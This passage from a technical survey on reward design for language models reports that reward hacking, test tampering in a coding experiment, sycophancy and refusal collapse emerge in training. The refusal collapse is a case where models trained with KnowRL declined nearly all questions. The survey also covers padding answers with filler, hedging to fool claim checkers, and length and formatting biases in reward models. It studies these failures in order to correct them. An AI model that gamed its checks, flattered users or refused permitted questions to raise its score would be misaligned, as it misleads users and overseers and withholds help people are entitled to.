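| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
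| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The number of supported claims rose under the precision reward, so these answers did not lose detail. GPT-4o, the judge, still preferred the original model more often than not. With a small bonus for detail, both factuality measures improved again, but the answers became less useful because the model had added general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term corrected this, and the team's main model uses it without the detail bonus. No human raters checked the results, so the preference figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

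A relevance bonus of 0.1 is small next to the factuality term. In the painter example, it would raise the original draft's score from 0.64 to 0.74, still well below the 0.95 for facts about painting. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five training methods, including this one, and found irrelevant answers that scored highly for factuality. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model admitted that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, a model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

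Amatya and colleagues use "filler" to mean claims that are supported but irrelevant. For every method that still produced long answers, they found filler in about two fifths of those answers. The reward from Chen and colleagues' formula rose with the amount of filler. The checker could also count near-duplicate claims separately, such as two statements that the same woman was a community leader.

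These results show that filler increases the reward, but they are weaker evidence that training increases filler. The rerun of Chen and colleagues' method used about a tenth of the original training, and its reward barely moved. The untrained model also wrote filler. Its biographies contained about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per answer, compared with 1.1 after training. The two-fifths figure may also be too high. Where two human annotators agreed on a claim's relevance, they confirmed only 55% of the automatic filter's "irrelevant" labels, compared with 99% of its "relevant" labels.

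### Saying less

The incentive to omit claims is stronger when a single error reduces the whole reward to zero. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a reward of 1 if every sentence in an answer is supported and 0 otherwise. If a model gets each sentence right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it receives this reward for 95% of one-sentence answers but only 36% of 20-sentence answers. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

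The team also tried rewarding coverage of key points, using a rubric that other models wrote for each question. The DeepSeek results show how much the choice of reward affected the model.

| Training reward | Share of answers fully supported | Coverage of key points | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| All-or-nothing support | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
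| Key points only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Support, key points and relevance | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |

The detail bonus in the third row is $0.1\log(1+F)$. Going from 9 supported sentences to 20 adds about 0.07 to the reward, so the longer answer has a lower expected reward if its chance of being error-free is more than about 7 percentage points lower. The last row weights full support at 0.5, key points at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1, so an answer with one mistake can still get some reward for what it covers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same trade-off in a milder form, falling from 16.0 factual sentences to 11.7 under the all-or-nothing reward.

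The checker in this experiment examined every sentence, but the model received a single yes or no for the whole answer. Under $F/(T+1)$, by contrast, one unsupported claim among 20 lowers the reward by only about 0.05. The sharpest loss of content therefore came from the yes-or-no reward, the coarser of the two. $F/(T+1)$ was still an outcome reward, since Chen and colleagues gave every token in an answer the same advantage.

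A reward for declining to answer can lead a model to refuse almost every question, which is the extreme case of omission. In KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reran, a correct answer scores 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $3p-1$, so refusing has a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds. In four of their runs, the model ended up refusing about 97% to 100% of questions. In a fifth, which used a lower learning rate and preparatory training on worked examples, the model refused about 0.2%.

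An accuracy metric that leaves out refusals can rise even when a model answers fewer questions correctly. Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's released model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its accuracy was 5.7%, up from 2.0% for the model it started from, but it refused 93% of the questions. It answered two correctly, compared with nine for the starting model.

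*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a general rule for such rewards. If a correct answer earns $r$, "I don't know" earns $b$ and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model with success rate $p$ should keep attempting answers when $pr/b > 1$. KnowRL's correctness reward fits this form if 1 is added to each value, giving $r = 3$ and $b = 2$. The rule also covers other verdicts that can't be checked automatically, such as declaring code free of bugs. In experiments on logic problems, bug-finding and school mathematics, no run that started above the threshold collapsed. Some runs that started slightly below it also survived, because training raised the success rate before the unchecked verdict could replace the attempts.

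### When a hedge is honest

A model can also keep a doubtful claim and soften it. This is honest if the hedge is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the accuracy. For example, most but not all of the claims marked "probably" should turn out to be true. A hedge is an exploit when the model adds it because of how the checker handles the wording.

Suppose the draft about the painter says that she "may have studied in Rome". The effect depends on the checker:

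- If the extractor skips the sentence as unverifiable, hedging all three unsupported claims raises precision from 0.70 to 1.00.
- If the verifier accepts it because "may" is hard to contradict, the claim even counts as supported.
- If the checker ignores the "may" and tests the plain claim, an honest hedge earns no credit.

Skipping hedged claims can produce hedging that looks calibrated, since the model gains most by hedging the claims it is least sure of. But under $F/(T+1)$, a checkable claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported exceeds the current score. A model scoring 0.9 therefore gains by hedging a claim that is 80% likely to be supported as well as one that is 10% likely. If it writes "may" in both, the reader cannot tell which is more likely.

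Vague wording works in a similar way. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example about an 1886 strike in Chicago, assigning a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. "Several" is the better choice when sources disagree about the number, but a reward for each supported claim would give it the same credit even if the model knew the exact figure.

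The most direct evidence on hedging as an exploit comes from image captions. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge model lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then checks each against the image. The judge has instructions to count a hedge as an error when the image is clear. A further penalty multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\big(-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

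where $n_{\text{amb}}$ counts phrases such as "possibly" and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length. If the judge finds no differences at all, the caption gets a neutral reward, which keeps a non-committal caption from earning full marks.

Hedging phrases made up 1.75% of the words without the extra penalty and 0.89% with it. False claims per caption (1.60 and 1.52) and omissions (0.76 and 0.80) hardly changed, so many of the hedges seem to have been unnecessary. However, the comparison is between two trained models, so it cannot show that the claim-based reward increased hedging. The reward was also one number per caption, and none of these experiments shows a model learning to hedge from a token-level reward.

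### Reward models that punish doubt

Reward models trained on human preferences tend to discourage hedging instead. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave negative scores to expressions of doubt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment in which Leng and colleagues added a numerical confidence to otherwise identical answers, and reward models gave higher scores to the answers with higher stated confidence.

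Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. A reward model that reliably distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained the hedge.

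Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference between the averages, and removed that direction from the activations before computing the score. Overall, the models then scored hedged answers above direct ones more often than before. Each model scored the direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly.

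The scorer determines whether a model earns more reward by adding hedges or by hiding uncertainty. A claim checker that skips hedged sentences rewards extra hedging, while a preference-based reward model rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### Charging for each claim

Liu and Wang replaced precision with a fixed cost per claim. With $z_k = 1$ for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the reward is

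$$\sum_k (z_k - 0.6)$$

After a fixed deduction of 0.6 per claim, each supported claim earns 0.4 and each unsupported one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it is more than 60% likely to pass. In the painter example, the original draft earns 1.0 and the corrected biography 2.8, while the single safe claim now earns only 0.4. But the 20 facts about painting earn 8.0, so Liu and Wang set the whole reward to −1 if the claims fail a separate test of relevance. If the deduction is raised to 1.0, a supported claim earns nothing and the safest policy is to make no claims. At that setting, their model became more conservative and covered fewer of the expected facts.

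Their model also states a confidence $p_k$ for each claim. They first tried to train accuracy and confidence together by adding $1-(z_k-p_k)^2$ to the reward for each claim. For a fixed claim, this term is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. In training, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. Most claims had become correct by then, so high confidence usually earned more reward, and differences in the claims affected the reward more than differences in calibration. Another weakness of the joint reward is that a false claim stated with zero confidence still earns 0.4 after a penalty of 0.6.

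The solution was to train the two abilities separately. The model first learned from pairs of outputs that made the same claims with different confidences. The factuality reward then updated only the tokens that expressed claims, not the confidence tokens. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to draw out false statements, 84.4% of the resulting claims were correct, compared with 77.1% for Chen and colleagues' method. Some of that accuracy comes from omitting claims with a confidence below 0.8 from the final answer. The confidences were only moderately informative, since a correct claim received a higher value than an incorrect one about two times in three, where chance would give one in two.

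In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used labels instead of numbers. They checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning, marked the step reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 revise the answer to remove or soften anything that rested on unreliable steps. They then trained the model to produce both the labels and the revised answers. They trained smaller models further with on-policy distillation, which covered both the labels and the text.

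An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.6 on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Its score rose to 69.1 with the labelled examples and to 70.6 after distillation. A version trained to abstain when unsure scored 30.2, because refusals score zero on that measure. Reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward left the Qwen model at 65.2 but raised a Llama model of similar size from 61.5 to 68.0. The labelled examples raised the Llama model to 71.8.

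## Length, formatting and flattery under one score per answer

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score without counting its claims or steps, and policies trained on that score tend to write long answers, format them heavily and agree with the user.

### Longer answers, higher scores

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), readers' votes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). They then grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band, since better content should raise the reward even among answers of similar length.

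| Preferences | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Stack may look better because its answers were already near the length limit.

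The last column comes from a test in which the team replaced the reward model with the formula $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. This formula does not measure quality, but the models trained on it still beat the starting model about as often as those trained on the learned reward.

The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may favour long answers. But length cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without that penalty, the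 length-only model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

Changes to the reinforcement learning step reduced the growth in length but never removed it. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the penalty cut the average length from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the resulting model to the standard one only 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

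When a model reasons before answering, training can lengthen one part of its output but not the other. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), the final answers grew rapidly during training without a length penalty, while the thinking before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew at a moderate pace.

### Long wrong answers that escape correction

Answers can also get longer when the reward doesn't depend on length. A verifiable reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether it has 500 tokens or 5,000. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced part of the growth in reasoning models' answers to a division in the training formula. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, weights each token in answer $i$ by the answer's advantage divided by its length, $A_i/\ell_i$.

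In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 answers were right, each wrong answer had an advantage of about −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0012 in a 500-token wrong answer, but only −0.00012 in a 5,000-token one. Among right answers, the same division strengthens the update for short ones. Training therefore favours shorter answers when they are right and longer answers when they are wrong.

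Liu and colleagues found this division in five open-source programs for PPO, an older training method whose formula does not include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because software packs text into blocks of equal length.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which causes a separate bias. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, but if only 1 is right, it is 0.24. The same difference in reward then counts about twice as much on the harder question.

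The corrected method, Dr. GRPO, drops the standard deviation and replaces the answer's length with a constant. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version. At first, answers got longer as the reward rose in both runs. Under the original formula, they kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed, while the corrected formula limited this growth. It also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without reducing accuracy.

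*RL in Name Only* (2025) supports this explanation with a simpler training method. Models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones. It is less settled how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance. It argues that the effect is larger in GSPO, a newer variant that limits updates by whole answers instead of by tokens.

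Longer reasoning is weak evidence of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found self-checking, marked by words like "wait" and "aha", in the output of DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained without worked examples, self-checking was more frequent but did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

### Rewarding brevity

Long reasoning costs money and time, so developers often reward short answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common formula that gives a right answer $1 - \gamma\ell$ and a wrong one zero. The factor $\gamma$ is small so that correctness matters more than length. But when every answer in a group is right, the advantage becomes

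$$A_i = -\frac{\ell_i - \text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{std}(\ell)}$$

On easy problems, the penalty's scaling factor cancels out, so even a tiny penalty trains the model as strongly as a large one, and it teaches only brevity. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often lowers performance. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) suggests this also happens because the penalty falls on useful steps as well as padding.

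In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ShorterBetter, an earlier method that treats the shortest correct answer in each group as ideal and penalises longer ones. The target can therefore keep falling as the answers shrink. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems was stable by about step 200, then declined as the answers kept getting shorter. After 600 steps, the model's thinking section had zero tokens between its opening and closing tags.

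The team instead deducted 0.01 for each paragraph beyond the fewest in any correct answer. The model first dropped redundant steps, then began merging the remaining ones into longer paragraphs, much as the PURE models had learned to leave out blank lines. With a penalty of 0.1, the merging began much earlier. The team had no reward that prevented it, so they stopped training once the total length stopped falling.

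| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.8% | 4,053 | 85.6% | 508 |
| Paragraph penalty | 92.0% | 1,353 | 89.0% | 344 |
| Token penalty | 64.2% | 598 | 66.6% | 92 |

The paragraph penalty cut the text on MATH500 by two thirds without reducing accuracy. The comparison with the token penalty is not entirely fair, because the token penalty had a coefficient of 0.001. If that applied to each token, 1,000 extra tokens would cancel the entire reward for a right answer. A milder token penalty might have done less damage.

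Other developers limit the incentive directly. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the Light-R1 team capped the reward for shortening correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower penalty that reduces the reward for correct answers as words such as "wait" and "hmm" accumulate. The penalty does not apply to tasks where the model is supposed to think aloud. A model could avoid it by using words that aren't on the list, without reasoning more efficiently.

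### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting is easier to change than content, and many scorers reward it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers with a given kind of formatting, made copies without it, and had each scorer choose between the two versions. A scorer unaffected by formatting would choose the formatted version half the time.

| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emoji |
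|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |

All five scorers strongly preferred bold text, but their preference for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. Whether a policy learned to add emoji or avoid them would therefore depend on the scorer. ArmoRM rates several qualities separately before combining them, which may explain why it showed almost no preference for or against lists and emoji. It still chose bold text 98% of the time.

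Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences from which they had removed every example with lists, and it chose the list version 51% of the time. When they added enough pairs in which the answer with a list won to make up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of bold-text pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

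Policies trained on the biased scores used more lists and bold text. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring the policy's newest answers than when the policy learned from one fixed set of answers. With new answers, one round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as training on the fixed set with 60,000 prompts, and later rounds added more.

People like formatting too, which complicates the case against it. Zhang and colleagues studied data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. They found that people favoured long answers, bold text and lists, though usually less than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also favoured answers with emoji, but people did not.

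In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people more directly. They used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models strongly preferred lists, but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people preferred lists as well. For jargon and for vague answers, disagreement exceeded the 50% expected by chance.

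A preference for lists is therefore an error only when formatting outweighs content. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the worse answer.

### Style control on leaderboards

Leaderboards can reward the same habits as reward models. Chatbot Arena estimates a strength $\theta$ for each model, so that the chance of model A beating model B is $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$. Style control adds the differences in length and formatting to the calculation:

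$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + w \cdot (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ contains measurements such as the number of tokens and list items, and $w$ is how strongly each one predicts votes. The models' strengths then estimate how they would compare if their styles matched. The same method can control for length alone. It cannot separate voters' preference for length from their preference for the useful detail that makes an answer long, so it may underrate thorough models.

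Zhang and colleagues tested a related correction on eight models from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that normally uses GPT-4 as the judge. They ranked the models with an ordinary reward model, then with one trained to ignore bold text and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first, and a GPT-4 Turbo system rose from seventh to third. Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. Both reward models were built on Llama, and the researchers suspect both still favoured Llama's answers.

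### Taking a bias out of the reward model

Correcting a leaderboard does not change the training reward. Singhal and colleagues tried to fix the reward model itself by balancing its training data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13. It also cut the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, because the model had relied mostly on length. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

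Zhang and colleagues instead split the reward into two parts, a method first developed for length:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The sum of $r_{\text{quality}}$ and $r_{\text{format}}$ has to predict which answer people preferred. A further training term penalises any correlation between $r_{\text{quality}}$ and the amount of formatting, and encourages a correlation between $r_{\text{format}}$ and the amount of formatting. $r_{\text{format}}$ absorbs the bias, so the policy can train on $r_{\text{quality}}$ alone. The preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 85.1% to 89.7% for reasoning and fell from 98.3% to 97.2% for chat. Deleting every pair that contained formatting also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and reduced accuracy in all four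 categories of the test.

This method removes only the features that the designer measures, and the others can change in either direction. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried training on matched pairs. They took preference pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The reward model then learned to prefer the original winner over the altered loser. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The average conceals very different results:

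| Feature added to the rejected answer | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The two increases came from overcorrection. The reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less than people did, so reducing these preferences moved the models away from human judgement. The design of the pairs makes this likely, because the added feature appears only in losing answers and the reward model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. The increases are small, though, and each is based on 100 pairs.

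### Flattering words and agreement in substance

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sometimes it is only a few words, such as the opening "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Deleting that sentence leaves the advice unchanged. This kind of flattery is a local exploit, like the self-praise that models learned under rubric rewards. Many of the altered answers in the matched-pair experiment contained such flattery.

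Agreeing with a user's false belief is different because it changes which facts the answer includes and what it concludes. The agreement can be neutral in tone and contain no phrase that could be deleted to remove it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activations separated the three perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. Similar wording can therefore come from different internal processes, which limits what a penalty on particular phrases can achieve.

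Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that human feedback encourages a deeper kind of flattery, in which assistants adjust their answers to match the user's views. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer comments on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

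The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic used for training. They labelled each pair of answers for 23 features and fitted a model to predict which one people had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning, but no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

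The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On a set of 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer endorsing the user's mistake above a brief correction 95% of the time. The endorsements had an advantage because the team had chosen each one from 4,096 attempts using a closely related reward model. They usually scored below corrections that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time.

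Optimising for this reward had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased comments and repetition of users' mistakes increased. When the team instead sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, repetition of mistakes and adoption of users' suggested answers both decreased. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the study shows that the reward failed to remove it and sometimes added to it, but not that the reward created it.

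### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

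OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger. In some cases, the memory feature, which carries information between conversations, made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

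The update passed most of the company's checks:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded, so it was poorly placed to reveal the problem.
- Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy.

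OpenAI released the update because the ratings were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. The account, an early assessment, shows that adding a reward can cause harm by diluting another one, but without figures it cannot show how much each change contributed.

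### Where sycophancy enters training

New measurements suggest that much of the sycophancy in some models comes from training stages before preference optimisation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with preference optimisation, after each stage of training. Three tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the average over the three models.

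| Stage | Abandons a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 67.8% | 71.7% | 47.2% |
| After imitating example answers | 54.9% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| After preference optimisation | 52.3% | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Final model | 52.1% | 92.9% | 78.4% |

The large increases in sycophancy came when the models learned to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The biggest later increase followed training with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

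To look for a source of the sycophancy in the training data, the researchers found a direction in each model's activations that could make its answers either more sycophantic or less. They measured how strongly each training dataset activated this direction. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly consisted of example answers. The researchers treat this as suggestive evidence, because a dataset can activate the direction without causing the behaviour.

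The result weakens the claim that preference training is the main cause, but it does not contradict OpenAI's account. A habit can begin with example answers and still grow when a company adds a reward for users' approval. The models in the experiment were also small, and none of them learned from live user ratings.

The figures for pretrained models are the least certain. A pretrained model does not reliably hold a conversation, so its score may depend heavily on the prompt and on which replies the researchers discard. Definitions of sycophancy also vary. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring it and found that researchers were not testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

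Suppressing sycophancy can make a model too reluctant to change its answer. A model should change its answer when a user points out a real mistake, but a penalty for every changed answer would discourage these corrections too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) states this risk in its title. A useful test therefore has to measure separately how often a model gives up a right answer under pressure and how often it corrects a wrong one.

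## Finer and coarser rewards compared directly

Many of the experiments described so far changed the scorer or the task along with the fineness of the reward, so they cannot isolate the effect of fineness. The term "dense reward" is also ambiguous. It can mean a graded score for a whole answer, such as 0.7 for a program that passes seven of ten tests, or separate scores for particular steps or tokens. A graded score carries more information than a pass or fail but still gives every token in the answer the same advantage, whereas separate scores can single out a good or bad passage.

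### Partial credit for code

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt named the function that would test the solution, and the model could replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name. The all-or-nothing reward gave 3 points for passing every test and nothing otherwise, while the graded reward gave 3 points multiplied by the share of tests passed.

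Hacking took over slightly later with partial credit, but the delay was not statistically significant, and hacking ended at about the same level. The hack spread more slowly because the first 50 hacked answers earned a lower average advantage, not because the model took longer to find it.

An invented example shows why. In a group of 16 attempts, one hacks the tests and earns full marks, while the other 15 are honest but imperfect. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the honest attempts all score zero and the hack's advantage is 3.87. If five honest attempts pass 20% of the tests, five pass 50% and five pass 80%, partial credit cuts the hack's advantage to 1.76. The spread of the honest scores matters as well as their average. If all 15 passed half the tests, dividing by the standard deviation would bring the advantage back to 3.87, even with partial credit.

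Partial credit therefore makes honest attempts more competitive but leaves the loophole open, since the hack still earns full marks. It also caused answers in two runs, one of them without the loophole, to grow suddenly until they hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues did not see this with the all-or-nothing reward. They did not test scores placed at individual steps or tokens.

### Dividing credit without changing the ranking

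Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, studied both kinds of dense reward in an agent that repaired programs that failed to compile. Compiling is a weak test because an agent can pass it by commenting out the faulty line. When the team rewarded compilation alone, the share of programs that compiled rose early and then fell back, and correct repairs did not become more common.

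The team then gave 0.5 for a repair that compiled and 1 if a judge model also found it equivalent to a reference repair. Finally, they added a score for each step, but used it only to divide each attempt's update among its steps. If two equally long steps in a successful attempt score 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, so their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. In a below-average attempt, the weights are reversed, so the worse step gets more of the penalty.

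With the step scores, accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.53 and the average attempt shortened from 23.5 steps to 17.0. The step scores cannot rank a bad repair above a good one, because only the whole-attempt reward determines the ranking. An agent could still exploit them by shifting credit between steps. For example, the judge gave a higher base score to steps that ran the compiler, which might encourage needless checks. The shorter attempts suggest that this did not become a serious problem.

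Token-level feedback did worse on the same task. Li and colleagues tried two forms of distillation that gave the teacher hints the student would not have. Both did worse than ordinary training with outcome rewards, and one produced agents that tended to finish too early. The team's explanation is that most tokens in a long attempt matter little and dilute the signal from the few important decisions.

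### Early comparisons in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first careful comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school-level problems in GSM8K. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote many solutions and learned to imitate the ones a rule selected. The rule used the final answer, a scorer for whole solutions, or a scorer that picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step.

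People then checked the reasoning in solutions that had reached the right answer. One such solution claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct number of face masks. In every row of the table, a reward model chose the final solution from 96 attempts.

| Starting model | Selection rule in training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
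| Prompted with five examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted with five examples | Whole-solution scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Trained on human solutions | No reinforcement learning | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Trained on human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Trained on human solutions | Whole-solution scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Trained on human solutions | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

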